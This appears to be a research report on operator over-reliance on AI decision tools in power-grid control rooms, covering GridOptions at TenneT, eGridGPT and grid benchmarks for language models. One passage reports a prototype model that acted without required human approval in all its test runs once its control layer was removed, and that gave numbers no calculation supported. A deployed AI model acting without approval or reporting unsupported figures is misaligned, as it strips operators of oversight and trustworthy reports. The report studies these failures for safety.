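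These are the strongest results so far from grid staff using this kind of recommender. They suggest that people improved on the AI's recommendations more reliably than the recommendations improved on people's work. But small adjustments are not always safe, and the penalties do not show whether participants accepted bad advice. *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) assessed GridOptions at TenneT, but operators' experience of a tool also does not show whether they catch its errors.

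Another PNNL experiment, described in the laboratory's news release *Want Better AI?* (2023), came closer to that question. A machine-learning program classified 124 events on the eastern US grid as either malfunctioning generators or something less important. It was right about 85% of the time, and many of its errors came during complex disturbances. After spending a few hours studying which events it got right and wrong, experts predicted its performance on new cases more accurately than its own confidence scores did.

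This supports the earlier argument that operators who know where a tool fails can choose what to check. But the experts had time to study the errors, and they were asked to predict the program's reliability, not to run a grid while receiving its advice.

More recently, PNNL has worked with practicing operators. In the training sessions with four utilities, according to Fallon, the trainer rated how well operators understood the state of the grid but did not test their reliance on AI. The laboratory is now developing a 12-hour course in critical thinking and plans to record which displays operators open after an event, such as a generator trip. Researchers will compare these steps with an ideal sequence. If an operator takes four of five ideal steps, misses one and adds an unnecessary one, the score is 4/(4 + 1 + 1), or 0.67. Researchers could also use these records to check whether an operator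 looked at any other evidence before accepting a recommendation.

### Experiments in which some advice was wrong

Research outside the grid has measured how often people abandon a correct answer after seeing a wrong AI suggestion. *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) tested 108 people on meal planning for diabetes. Each participant answered 20 questions, first alone and then with an AI suggestion. The suggestion was wrong in 486 of the 2,160 cases. Participants had first answered correctly in 203 of those 486 cases, and they switched to a wrong answer in 94 of the 203 (46%).

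Careless mistakes may explain some of these changes, but they cannot account for the 46% rate. When the AI was right, participants who had started with the right answer ended with a wrong one only 5% of the time (62 of 1,193). The same participants also relied too little on good advice during the same task. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they corrected their answer in only 42% of cases (200 of 481).

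When the AI gave wrong advice, participants kept 54% of their correct answers. In the drone-security experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, people who saw only the AI's verdict had a score close to this, but those who used its chat interface scored far lower. No single figure can therefore be treated as the normal rate of over-reliance.

People in military training are a closer match to grid operators. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants identified a target in a hypothetical scenario, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets were less prone to automation bias than the public.

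Their training may be the reason, since it covers both high-stakes decisions and the use of AI, but the researchers say they cannot prove this. Of the 529 cadets invited, 44.6% completed the survey, and they may have differed from the rest. The survey also took a median of 12 minutes, so it cannot show how the same cadets would use a targeting system on a long night shift.

In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025), 35 qualified medical providers from six health systems decided under time pressure whether simulated injured children needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. Each worked through 12 cases, some without AI, some with an AI summary of the patient's condition, and some with both a summary and a recommendation. The researchers simulated the AI and sometimes made it wrong.

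Providers made more correct decisions with the summary and recommendation than without AI, and they took no longer. The summary alone did not clearly improve decisions, but the difference between the two forms of AI support was not significant. Many providers formed a view as the information came in, then used the recommendation at the end as a check. Some liked this, while others feared it would bias them. The result is a good reason not to withhold imperfect advice from trained people, although average accuracy cannot rule out over-reliance.

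### Whether the results carry over to certified operators

None of these experiments gives a rate that a network company could apply to its own control room. Raees and Papangelis warn that measurements from crowd workers may not represent real decisions, and call for more tests with people who know the field. Certified operators have procedures to consult and may be held accountable for mistakes, unlike volunteers planning meals for the first time.

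The results from cadets and trauma providers suggest that training helps, but expertise does not eliminate over-reliance. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, cite lawyers who submitted a court brief containing six cases that a language model had invented. The lawyers had professional duties and could have looked the cases up. We can't tell from one incident how often lawyers do this, but it shows that qualified people with something to lose can over-rely on AI outside a laboratory.

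Some effects may carry over better than the rates do. Mastrianni and colleagues discuss two earlier experiments in which non-experts under time pressure tended to stay with whichever answer came first. In one, participants saw an AI prediction at the start, and those with less time were less likely to move away from it when it was wrong. In the other, participants decided before seeing the recommendation, and those with less time were more likely to keep their own answer.

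If the same is true of grid operators, a recommendation that appears with the alarm is riskier than one that appears after the operator has looked at the grid. This is inferred from other people's behaviour, and nobody has confirmed it in a grid control room. Delaying the recommendation also has a drawback, because an operator with 15 minutes to correct a violation may not have time to form a separate view first.

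The PNNL participant was also new to ACAT, so his experience is better evidence about the first days with a poor tool than about the later period, when over-reliance is most likely. Asking professionals about their intentions does not fill this gap. In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) asked 134 industrial decision-makers how willing they were to rely on a system, but did not test whether they accepted wrong advice from it.

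### Whether the experiments themselves cause over-reliance

Experiments may encourage the over-reliance that researchers report, because participants often have little to gain from careful thought and can finish fastest by agreeing with the AI. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) identifies the usual incentives in such experiments as a cause of over-reliance, and a different incentive scheme reduced it significantly in a test with 180 participants. A network company could create similar incentives in its control room if it rewards speed, or questions operators only when they depart from a recommendation.

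Experiments may also remove the information that people need to judge advice. *Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?* (2025) gave participants a simulated AI that suggested the best target in five of eight trials, a poorer one in two and the worst in one. Participants were not told how accurate the AI was or whether their decisions were right. The aim was to isolate the effect of the visual display, but this also left participants with little chance to learn when to distrust the AI. Nguyen and colleagues deliberately included errors made with high confidence and correct verdicts given with low confidence, so participants could not rely on the AI's stated confidence either.

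Lack of feedback can be realistic, however. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) withheld it during eight financial decisions because professionals often learn late, or never, whether they were right. Grid operators can see within minutes, from the next contingency analysis, whether a remedial action cleared a violation. But an operator who pays generators to change their output in case a line fails will usually never find out whether a cheaper action would have been enough.

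The AI's frequent errors in the experiments probably also make over-reliance look rarer than it would be in practice. The AI was wrong on 30% of the alerts in the drone experiment and 22.5% of the answers in the diabetes experiment. Participants who see an error every few minutes have reason to stay alert, while an operator with a good recommender might go weeks without seeing one. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate tool than with one whose accuracy varied.

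Using so many errors lets researchers run fewer trials. If each trial takes ten minutes, roughly as long as the trials with ACAT, observing operators' responses to 100 wrong recommendations would take 2,000 trials (about 333 hours of operators' time) when 5% of recommendations are wrong, but about 333 trials (56 hours) when 30% are. Network companies could spread the trials out by adding an occasional wrong recommendation to the simulator training that operators already attend. They could also record each operator's own judgement before the recommendation appears.

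## TenneT's GridOptions: several options instead of one recommendation

GridOptions, which operators at TenneT use in a working control room, gives them a range of plans to compare, whereas ACAT gave its user one list of actions to accept, change or ignore. Its designers argue that offering several plans makes over-reliance less likely. TenneT's operators found the tool easy to use, but the published evaluation did not test whether they notice bad plans.

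### Why switching is cheap but hard to plan

TenneT first used GridOptions on a part of the Dutch 110-kilovolt grid where land is cheap and many solar parks want to connect. Growing local generation has changed the power flows there, so operators have to intervene more often. In *GridOptions Tool*, Viebahn, Kop and colleagues describe a wider capacity shortage in the Netherlands, with refused new connections, postponed maintenance and rising payments to generators for changing their output.

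Switching can relieve a congested line without paying a generator to change its output. Inside a substation, lines connect to busbars (heavy metal conductors), and a switch called a busbar coupler joins one busbar to another. When an operator opens the coupler, the substation behaves like two separate points in the network, and some of the power takes a different route. This costs little because it uses existing equipment. But it removes a path that the grid might need after a failure, so every new layout needs its own contingency analysis.

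The number of possible layouts grows very quickly with the number of substations. GridOptions can rearrange nine substations in the area. If, for example, each can run with its coupler closed or in one of four split arrangements, there are 5⁹, or 1,953,125, layouts. GridOptions considers only those with at most three open couplers, which leaves 5,989 in this example. Operators can also change the layout during the day, and choosing one of these layouts for each of 24 hours gives a 91-digit number of possible schedules.

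NESO, which operates Great Britain's electricity system, notes in *Network Topology Optimisation* that searching by hand becomes harder once two or three switching actions are involved. *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025) reports that network companies still make very little use of switching, and this difficulty may help explain why. NESO found software similar to GridOptions partly developed and in use at 13 network companies. In most cases a support team runs the calculations and then advises the operators, whereas at TenneT the operators explore the results themselves.

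### How the tool finds a varied set of plans

A plan in GridOptions sets the layout for every time step of the next day. The tool scores plans on five objectives: the highest loading with all equipment in service, the highest loading after any single failure, the number of times the layout changes, the number of open couplers, and the amount of switching each change requires. Lower is better on all five, but the objectives conflict because more switching can often reduce the loading.

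The search first quickly approximates the flows in every permitted layout at every time step. A filter then keeps layouts that stay within their limits for long periods and ensures there are several to choose from at any time of day.

Next, the software combines these layouts into plans. It gives each objective a weight and finds the plan with the lowest total penalty. Suppose a day has three periods and there are two layouts. Layout A has no penalty except in the middle period, when heavy loading adds 10 points. Layout B adds 3 points in every period. If each change of layout adds 2 points, the best plan is to start in A, use B for the middle period and switch back, for a total of 2 + 3 + 2 = 7 points. If each change adds 4 points, that plan totals 11, and the best plan is to stay in B all day for 9. Neither weighting is correct in itself, so the software tries many random sets of weights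 and collects the best plans from each.

This still leaves far too many plans for anyone to read, so the software groups them by the substations they switch. From each group it keeps the best plan on each objective, the plan with the best average, and a few that rarely change the layout. Engineers call this approach quality-diversity optimisation, because it looks for good plans of different kinds, whereas a search for the top 20 plans might return 20 near-copies. About 20 to 30 plans remain for each day. The grid software TenneT already uses in operations then runs a full contingency analysis on each.

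None of these steps uses a model trained on data. Koster (2025), in *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, a thesis at Delft University of Technology (TU Delft), calls the tool a preprogrammed optimisation algorithm, although most papers about it call it AI. The tool's mistakes are therefore more likely to come from a wrong forecast or a missing criterion than from gaps in training data.

TenneT first deployed a simpler version because a new search every day took too long and operators would have had to understand a set of unfamiliar plans each time. It ran the search on past days instead and used the results to draw up a fixed shortlist, which it could update about once a month after discussing new plans with operators. Each day, the tool only tests the shortlist against the new forecast. Even so, simple plans often reduced the loading of congested lines by 10 to 20%. TenneT Netherlands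 has since introduced a platform that runs standard security calculations at least ten times faster, according to IT Brief UK's *TenneT Netherlands deploys ReFlow for faster grid checks* (2026). This could make daily searches practical, but operators would still need time to understand the new plans.

### From a forecast overload to a chosen plan

Viebahn and colleagues recorded how operators used GridOptions and described the process in 20 steps. The operator first chooses a day and a forecast version, which determine the data on every later screen.

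The operator first sees the default plan, which keeps every coupler closed. A table shows the highest loading for each hour, with and without a failure, and marks worrying hours in yellow or red. On one example day described by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, a failure would have caused overloads in many hours under the default plan. The operator opens a second table to see which lines are affected and how badly.

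The operator adds the alternative plans only after that. On the example day, one plan switched two substations in the morning and removed the overloads in all but one time step. The operator opens the detailed table for that plan, checks which lines are still heavily loaded, and looks at a drawing of each substation to see which switches to operate. The operator still has to decide how to handle the remaining overload, perhaps by trying another plan or asking a generator to produce less, and people also carry out the switching.

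This order partly protects operators from being out of the loop, because they examine the problem before seeing any solution. But the tool does not require them to think of their own remedy before it shows the options.

### The argument for evaluative AI

Tim Miller proposed evaluative AI in 2023 as an alternative to recommendations with explanations. According to Koster's summary, people often ignore an explanation or trust it blindly, so Miller would have the software present evidence for and against several decisions and leave the judgement to the person. For example, one plan might reduce the highest loading to 85% but need three rounds of switching, while another needs only one round but leaves the loading at 95%. An operator who expects a storm might prefer the lower loading, and one with few field staff might prefer less switching.

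Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, state that GridOptions applies this idea and so mitigates both over-reliance and under-reliance. They argue for this but report no experiment. Their argument assumes that operators have enough time to compare the plans and actually do so, that comparing them exposes a bad one, and that the plans do not all contain the same error.

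Operators may take whichever plan is listed first. GridOptions lets them sort and filter the table by different objectives, so no plan is officially the best, but each sort still puts one plan at the top. If an operator always sorts by loading and takes the first plan, the other 20 or so have no influence on the decision. TenneT could check for this by recording how often operators open the details of a second plan before choosing, and how often they choose a plan other than the first.

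Comparing options exposes a bad plan only if its fault affects a value shown in the table. For *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids*, Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues (2026) showed possible layouts to operators at European transmission companies and asked, "would you switch this topology, and if not why?" The answers produced a list of practical constraints, including safe voltages and coordination with neighbouring grids. De Oliveira, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) point out in *Special Report for SC C2 Power System Operation and Control* that many promising academic methods fail because they ignore such constraints. The first version of GridOptions also left voltage out of its objectives. The interviews with operators are direct evidence that they can find faults in a proposed layout, but the question prompted them to look for faults, and an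 operator choosing from a list at the end of a shift has no such prompt.

An error in the forecast affects every plan. Koster watched a senior operator deal with an overload that the forecast had missed, caused by a plant that had declared an output of 0 megawatts but was producing 70. Loading on one part of the grid rose to 110% and then 120%. The operator tested two switching remedies in a simulation and found neither sufficient, so he isolated a section of the grid, which relieved the overload but left that area without a backup. He then arranged for two producers to reduce their output.

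Suppose three plans are forecast to put 80, 85 and 95 megawatts on a line with a limit of 100, but half of the 70 undeclared megawatts would also flow over the line under each plan. The real flows would be 115, 120 and 130 megawatts. The operator could compare the plans carefully, choose the best one and still overload the line. The full contingency analysis would not help, because it uses the same forecast. The operator in Koster's account instead found the cause by comparing the plant's declared output with live measurements.

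Whether an operator has time to compare several options depends on when the decision is made. Reading 25 plans for two minutes each takes 50 minutes. That may be acceptable the evening before, when TenneT makes its first security analysis for the next day, but not when an operator has 15 minutes to correct a violation. Koster saw operators in urgent situations concentrate on a single chart of line loading and ignore almost everything else. Showing several options is therefore most useful for planning and offers less protection against over-reliance in an emergency.

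### What TenneT's user evaluation measured

Viebahn and colleagues evaluated GridOptions with all eight of its users at the time, all senior operators. Each had a separate session in the control room, completed 11 small tasks with the tool and filled in a questionnaire about trust in AI tools. Three returned for a second session, in which they worked through broader tasks in their own way and then rated the tool's usability and their workload. The researchers chose two of them because they had done very well in the first session, and the third because he had done less well.

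| Measure | Score (0 to 100) | Operators |
|---|---|---|
| Success in the tasks | 90 | 8 |
| Trust in AI decision tools | 69.2 | 8 |
| Usability | 91.7 | 3 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 0 | 3 |
| Match with the steps the designers expected | 100 | 3 |
| Consistency between operators | 99.3 | 3 |

No operator failed any of the 11 tasks. Four needed no help, two had a question about the substation drawings, and two needed help more often. The group had little experience with AI tools and was neutral about relying on them, but positive about their potential.

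These are good usability results from working operators, but they are weak evidence about reliance. Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks included no case in which the tool offered a poor solution, so the operators had no bad advice to reject. A workload score of zero probably also means the test was easier than a difficult shift in the control room. Several of the researchers work for TenneT, and the lead researcher helped develop the tool, so an independent repeat would be useful.

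The operators' only departure from the expected sequence was that they sometimes skipped the substation drawings, because they already knew which switches a plan used. Relying on experience in this way is sensible with a fixed shortlist, but it could become risky if TenneT changed the list more often and an operator remembered an earlier version of a plan. It would be worth checking whether operators skip the drawings more often after a year with the tool.

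### The Delft design for two-way cooperation

For the Delft thesis, Koster observed eight operators over two half-shifts in TenneT's control room and spoke with four of them. The thesis contains very little direct comment from operators on GridOptions, which was still at an early stage, but Koster reports that they consulted it to compare its options with their own judgement. They complained mainly about the forecasts, which were updated only every one to three hours and did not show why an overload would occur. Operators had to search several separate systems to find the reason, and they did so partly because they were responsible for the decision.

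This suggests that over-reliance on GridOptions was not a serious problem at the time, but two half-shifts are a small sample. Operators who distrust the forecast also have a reason to check a tool that depends on it, and they would have less reason to check if forecasts improved.

Information in GridOptions flows only one way. The tool presents plans, and operators cannot ask it to improve one or to test an idea of their own. This is also a gap in its use of evaluative AI, because an operator's own idea gets no supporting or opposing evidence unless it happens to be on the list. Koster and colleagues designed a version in which operators can set the terms of the search, and adapted it to the time available:

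- **In real time,** the operator limits the search to one region and a few minutes of calculation, and aims for a single plan that can be adopted quickly.
- **Later the same day,** the operator might notice that most of the good plans use the same arrangement at one substation. The operator fixes that arrangement, asks for the best addition at a second substation, and builds up a set of plans to use in stages if the overload gets worse.
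- **A day ahead,** the operator compares several forecasts. The software tests the plans made for one forecast against another, to find a plan that works under both.

Testing plans against different forecasts partly addresses shared errors. If one forecast has strong wind in the north and another has weak wind, a plan that depends on the wind will fail in one of them. Such testing would not have revealed the undeclared 70 megawatts if every forecast had used the plant's declaration. Asking operators to direct the search should also keep them thinking about the problem, although this is an argument rather than a finding.

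The design would alert operators when changing conditions make a plan less effective. That would save them from repeatedly checking every plan, but an operator who waits for the alert could make an error of omission, as the operators in Ohio did.

No operators tested the design, partly because the control room was short-staffed. Koster showed a mock-up to two TenneT experts in separate one-hour sessions. Both liked being able to follow a plan as the forecast changed. The lead engineer questioned how much control operators needed, and thought the software should ideally do the whole search well once it had the right constraints. This is a disagreement about the tool's purpose. If the search is reliable, more human input could waste time or make the plans worse, but operators who never shape a plan may become less able to judge one.

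### Explanations, confidence levels and deciding first

Designers have other ways to discourage over-reliance, but the evidence on them in this report comes from outside the grid. In the diabetes experiment by Chen and colleagues, each participant received one of six kinds of additional help after seeing the AI's suggestion. Eighteen people received each kind, so the experiment could easily have missed small effects.

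The evidence on explanations is mixed. Chen and colleagues attribute better decisions to text explanations in their summary but to visual explanations in their detailed results. In the drone-security experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, explanations made people much less likely to resist wrong advice. Explanations might help grid operators more if they can be checked against other data, for example by naming the line that causes an overload. An explanation that only makes a plan sound reasonable could increase over-reliance.

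Showing confidence levels worked better. Participants who saw the AI's confidence beside their own made significantly more accurate decisions (p = 0.004), but average accuracy does not show whether they accepted wrong advice less often. Confidence levels also help only if they are realistic. De Oliveira and colleagues describe a method that forecasts the probability of grid congestion and misses fewer cases than a single-value forecast with the same rate of false alarms. GridOptions could use such a forecast to show how likely each plan is to fail, which would be more informative for an operator than a loading of 95%.

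Asking people to decide first did not prevent over-reliance in the diabetes experiment, where participants abandoned 46% of their correct answers when the AI was wrong. The experiment had no group that saw the suggestion immediately, so deciding first may have helped somewhat. Adding prompts to reflect, either questions from the AI or a request for the user's own feedback, did not significantly improve accuracy (p = 0.302 and 0.674, respectively).

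TenneT could easily have operators decide first in the evening analysis with GridOptions. After examining the default plan, the operator would note which substations they would switch before opening the alternatives. Even if this did not change the decision, it would give TenneT the record of independent judgement it needs to calculate the two reliance fractions.

A simulator exercise could compare these remedies. On some days, the best-looking plan would depend on a switch that the maintenance schedule lists as out of service. Operators would see that plan alone, in a list of alternatives, or in a list after writing down their own choice, and the researchers would count how often they accepted it. TenneT's eight senior operators would be too few to settle the question. If each faced one bad plan in each format, and four accepted it alone but only two accepted it in a list, the difference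 could easily be due to chance. Several network companies would have to run the same exercise and combine their results.

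## Language-model assistants for control rooms

GridOptions shows operators a table of plans in which every figure is calculated, while a language-model assistant replies in sentences. Language models are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict the next word, and this lets them answer questions, summarise documents and write code that runs other software. Several laboratories have built prototypes for control rooms, but there is little public evidence of operators using one on a live shift. The grid tests described below measured the software, not the people relying on it, so any judgement about over-reliance has to be based on argument and on research from other fields.

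### How eGridGPT would answer a question

One of the most fully described designs is eGridGPT, from the US laboratory formerly called NREL and now the National Laboratory of the Rockies. Suppose an operator asks how to protect a line that would overload if its neighbour failed. Choi, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *eGridGPT*, propose a workflow that comes down to five stages:

1. The system combines the question with live measurements and the latest contingency analysis.
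2. The language model drafts possible actions, which the operator does not yet see.
3. A digital twin, a simulated copy of the grid that uses recent data, tests each action, and the system drops those that fail.
4. The operator looks at the remaining options and can add a complication, such as a communications failure. The system then simulates them again.
5. The system removes any option that could cause a serious disruption and shows the rest to the operator, who decides.

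The model would learn general power engineering first, then the industry's standards, then the network company's own procedures and logs. Alternatively, it could look up relevant passages for each question and add them to the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. It would run on the company's own computers to comply with US security rules for the grid.

Choi and colleagues leave the decision to the operator because eGridGPT is not legally accountable and cannot carry out its own suggestions. But by the last stage the system has already filtered the options twice, so the operator has little reason to search for a fault. The fourth stage is a better safeguard because operators who add their own complications have to think about what could go wrong.

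### What exists so far

The only result in the 2024 report concerns office work. Engineers keep one model of the grid for real-time operation and another for planning, and the same equipment often has different names in each. A small language model, Mistral 7B, matched the names within a minute, a job that normally takes staff several weeks. To check the matches, the researchers simulated one event with both grid models and found close agreement in the flow on a major route and the frequency at one point. The time saved is useful, but the report did not test advice to operators.

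The laboratory also has a working digital twin that can replay years of data from the western US grid. A second report, *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024), proposes connecting the parts through an "orchestrator". If a simulation showed a cascading failure, for example, the orchestrator would write and run a program to look for a safer pattern of generation. *AVEVA PI System + AI* (Choi, 2025) describes a link between eGridGPT and control-room software as a proof of concept. *Generative AI for Grid Operations* (Kroposki) still lists full automation with the digital twin as the next step.

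The most recent working component is an alarm dashboard called SEA-IT, which runs on a local AI model. *Control Room of the Future*, a slide deck by Choi (2026), shows the dashboard but gives no error rate and does not name any network company that uses it. The slides also list obstacles, including scarce training data protected by confidentiality agreements and extreme events that the AI has never encountered.

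Other projects are at a similar stage. Argonne National Laboratory tried its assistant, GridMind, on standard test grids. The software company Graphwise and Norway's Statnett built Talk2PowerSystem, a chatbot for grid data. Graphwise's speaker profile *Alexander Anderson* advertises a live demonstration of the chatbot in May 2026, but this is not evidence that control rooms use it. In September 2026, Utility Dive reported a New York audit's warning of "growing dependency" on AI at utilities, but the warning concerned AI systems in general.

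### What operators could gain

US operators have to follow several thousand pages of rules. Choi and colleagues counted 1,926 pages in the national reliability standards alone, and regional and company rules make up the rest. An assistant that found the right emergency procedure in seconds would leave the operator more time to apply it.

The case is even stronger for alarms. The second eGridGPT report estimates that operators in Texas normally receive about 1,000 a day but may have faced more than 100,000 a day, or more than one per second, during the winter storm of February 2021. Nobody can read them all, so without a summary, even an imperfect one, operators would realistically ignore most of them.

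Operators also have to look in many places for information. Each has eight monitors on average, besides the large wall displays. Asking an assistant a question in ordinary language could replace some of the searching that Koster saw at TenneT. New staff might benefit most, since they could ask what a procedure means without interrupting a colleague, but they are also the least likely to notice a wrong answer.

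In a manufacturing study, Figliè and colleagues gave 134 industrial decision-makers either a chat assistant or a dashboard. Chat reduced mental workload overall and made the easier tasks faster, but both advantages shrank as the tasks became more complex, and neither interface was consistently more accurate. If grid operators respond similarly, an assistant would help more with finding a limit or a procedure than with planning a switching sequence.

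### Errors that are hard to see in a sentence

Gaps in a numerical recommender's output are often visible. If a table of plans has no column for voltage, an operator can notice that the software has not scored it. But a language model's sentence such as "opening the coupler relieves the line and keeps the area secure" sounds complete even if the voltage was never calculated. *Human-Supervised Artificial Intelligence Researchers in Electric Power Systems* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research institute of China Southern Power Grid, warns that a fluent answer may break the laws of circuits or overlook an equipment limit. Such an answer may also cite a real standard that applies to a different region or voltage level, and an operator who checks only that the standard exists will miss the mistake.

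Stated confidence has a similar problem. In a sample exchange on Kroposki's slides, the assistant forecasts higher demand in two hours with "95% probability". An operator cannot tell from the sentence whether a forecasting program calculated that figure or the language model produced it as plausible text. The figure is reliable only if about 95 of every 100 such predictions come true, and a company would need a record of past predictions to check this.

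Language models also tend to answer when they should decline. *PS-HalluBench* (Chowdhury, Rahman and Li, 2026) tested ten models on 200 power-system questions without giving them any other software. On one group of questions, the models were right 78% of the time when the question contained enough information, but only 41% of the time when it did not and the correct response was to say so.

An assistant may also accept a false premise in a question. In one of the test questions, a line is out of service and an unreliable report suggests that part of the network is cut off. The model has to work out how much temporary generation that part needs, but it should first check whether other lines still connect it. Across the ten models, only 55% of answers to questions with a false premise were correct. The researchers had not told the models to challenge premises, so a control-room assistant with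 that instruction might do better.

In the 2003 blackout, a MISO operator wrongly believed that a tripped line was in service while colleagues were trying to find out why their software kept failing. If that operator had asked an assistant for the cause and said the line was in service, an assistant that accepted the premise would have looked for the cause elsewhere. The operator might then have felt surer of the mistake, because a second source seemed to agree.

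A chat interface can also make wrong advice more persuasive, as one did in the drone-security experiment. Choi and colleagues expect operators to consider recommendations more readily when they can see the reasons, but a language model can write convincing reasons for a bad recommendation.

### Taking the numbers away from the language model

Developers can prevent some of these errors by letting the language model choose calculations but not supply results. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) describes such a prototype, built on a digital twin of the Greek transmission network. The model picks from a fixed list of analysis tools. A separate software layer checks each request, runs the tool and inserts the resulting numbers into the answer, each with its unit and time. The operator must approve any action that would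 change the system or send a notification before it is carried out.

The main model completed 93.7% of its tasks over 590 runs. When the researchers removed the control layer, calculations supported the numbers in only 39.2% of the same model's answers, and the model acted without approval in all 45 runs that required it. The layer therefore does much more than an instruction to be careful could, and it adds only 12 to 16 milliseconds to each request. It guarantees that an operator approves an action, but the operator may do so without examining it.

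### What a power-flow calculation can and cannot check

A power-flow calculation works out the voltages and line flows that result from a given pattern of generation, demand and connections. It is a good test of a proposed action if the pattern is right. The second eGridGPT report gives an example of how the pattern can be wrong. A line shows a flow of 58 megawatts although the circuit breakers at its ends read as open, so at least one of these readings must be wrong.

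Suppose this line is one of three identical parallel lines, each with a limit of 100 megawatts, and that the flow reading is correct. The three lines carry 174 megawatts in total. If one fails, the other two carry 87 each, which is safe. But the grid model uses the breaker readings, so it treats the line as disconnected. In the model, the other two lines already carry 87 megawatts each, and losing one would put all 174 on the other.

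The operator asks the assistant how to remove this overload, and it proposes moving 74 megawatts of generation to the receiving side. The power-flow calculation correctly confirms that the remaining line would then carry exactly 100 megawatts after a failure. But the overload does not exist, so the company would be paying generators unnecessarily. The operator should have asked why the two readings disagreed, which a call to the substation could have answered.

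The opposite error is more dangerous. If the line is disconnected but the model includes it, the calculation predicts a safe 87 megawatts when the true figure is 174. MISO's monitoring software made this kind of error in 2003 when it treated Harding–Chamberlin as still in service. State estimation is partly meant to reconcile conflicting readings, and Choi and colleagues say it solves about 99.9% of cases. But a solved case can still contain a wrong breaker position, and running more simulations from the same model will not reveal it.

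Power flow also describes only a steady state. Meng and colleagues point out that it cannot show whether the grid stays stable after a disturbance, which requires a separate dynamic simulation. An assistant that reports a proposal as "verified by simulation" should therefore name the type of simulation and the breaker positions assumed in it.

### PNNL's work on language models and explicit rules

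By early 2024, PNNL had built ChatGrid, a question-and-answer tool for grid data (PNNL, 2024). *Connecting Minds* (Chen and Anderson, 2025), the laboratory's main study of the subject, proposes 20 uses of language models that network companies could realistically adopt, five each in operations, asset management, planning, and energy management and protection. It describes the purpose and method of each use and gives sample inputs and outputs, but does not test the uses with operators.

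To address the errors of language models, the laboratory's 2026 partnership with Amazon Web Services will test neuro-symbolic AI, which combines the pattern recognition of machine learning with explicit knowledge and reasoning about the physics of the grid. In principle, a rule that no line may exceed its emergency limit could block a proposal that violated it, however persuasive the text. Such rules could not correct the breaker reading in the example above, because the faulty model breaks no physical law.

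PNNL (2026) describes plans to develop and evaluate these tools but gives no results yet. The intended uses include deciding where to shut off power during wildfires and how to keep it flowing in a hurricane. PNNL also wants help with data centres, whose demand can change sharply within tens of milliseconds. No operator can read advice that fast, so an assistant could help only by preparing a plan beforehand, which automatic equipment would have to carry out.

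### How current models score on grid tasks

The models in Chowdhury and colleagues' test did worst at finding violated limits, a central part of operators' work. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and for all ten models together.

| Type of question | GPT-5.4 | All ten models |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating electrical values or the best decision | 60 | 31 |
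| Working out how the network is connected | 70 | 30 |
| Finding violated limits | 62.5 | 21.75 |
| Judging whether a premise is valid | 87.5 | 55.25 |
| Judging whether there is enough information | 87.5 | 58.75 |
| All questions | 73.5 | 39.35 |

The average is low partly because the researchers included several small, older models and deliberately wrote hard questions. But a US control room may not be able to use the best model, GPT-5.4, which the researchers accessed over the internet, because Kroposki notes that security rules currently allow no cloud services there. The best model the researchers ran on their own computers, Qwen3.5-27B, scored 55%.

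GPT-5.4 did much better with access to reliable data and software. It answered 39 of the 40 connection questions correctly when given verified information about the network's connections, up from 28 without it. In a separate test, it had to find the best places for up to three generators on a small network. It succeeded in 8 of 40 cases alone and in 28 when it could test ten ideas in a simulator over five rounds.

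Those five rounds took a median of more than seven minutes. A simple rule of thumb with the same simulator found the best answer in 22 cases and took a fraction of a second, although its choices were further from the best one on average. Conventional software may still give better advice on well-defined numerical problems.

*PowerBench* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well nine newer models could answer questions by searching artificial maintenance records and hourly measurements for 761 devices, with five minutes per question. The best model, GPT-5.6-Sol, scored 74.2%. It answered at least 85% of questions about a single device correctly, but only 48.7% of those that compared several. On the comparison questions, Kimi-K3 put 98.7% of its answers in the required format but got only 2.7% right, so correct formatting was almost no indication that an answer was correct.

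These scores go out of date quickly. In December 2025, *Advanced AI fails test on grid knowledge* (Behr, 2025) reported that GPT-5 had come first in a test by the Electric Power Research Institute. OpenAI has since released several stronger models.

### Summarising documents and advising on switching

A network company could reasonably allow an assistant to summarise documents long before allowing it to advise on live switching. An operator can usually check a summary by opening the page it cites, and a mistake does no harm until someone acts on it. Switching advice depends on the state of the grid at that moment, so it can become wrong while the operator is reading it, and an error takes effect as soon as the operator follows the advice.

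Like switching advice, an alarm summary can influence what an operator does, even though it recommends nothing. If an assistant leaves out an important alarm, the operator may miss the problem, as FirstEnergy's operators did in 2003 when their alarm software failed. Operators should therefore be able to check the original alarms easily, and a company could test the assistant on past emergencies to count how often its summaries omit an important alarm.

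In Kroposki's sample exchange, the assistant groups the alarms, offers to run a new power-flow calculation and then offers to change the output of power stations, all within a few lines. Each time, the operator answers yes or no. A needless calculation does little harm, but a needless change in generation costs money and could overload a line. If both need only the same one-letter answer, an operator who has approved several harmless steps may approve the next without looking closely. The company could require the operator to open the contingency results before the assistant accepts a yes to any change on the grid.

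Switching advice also needs a form that other software can test. *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid* (2026) describes a language model that writes its proposals in a restricted format, so standard grid software can read and check them before anyone acts. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) tests assistants on contingency analysis and remedial actions, using a hidden program to recalculate the physics of each answer. It also scores whether an assistant supports its report with evidence, which matters to an operator deciding how much of the report to recheck.

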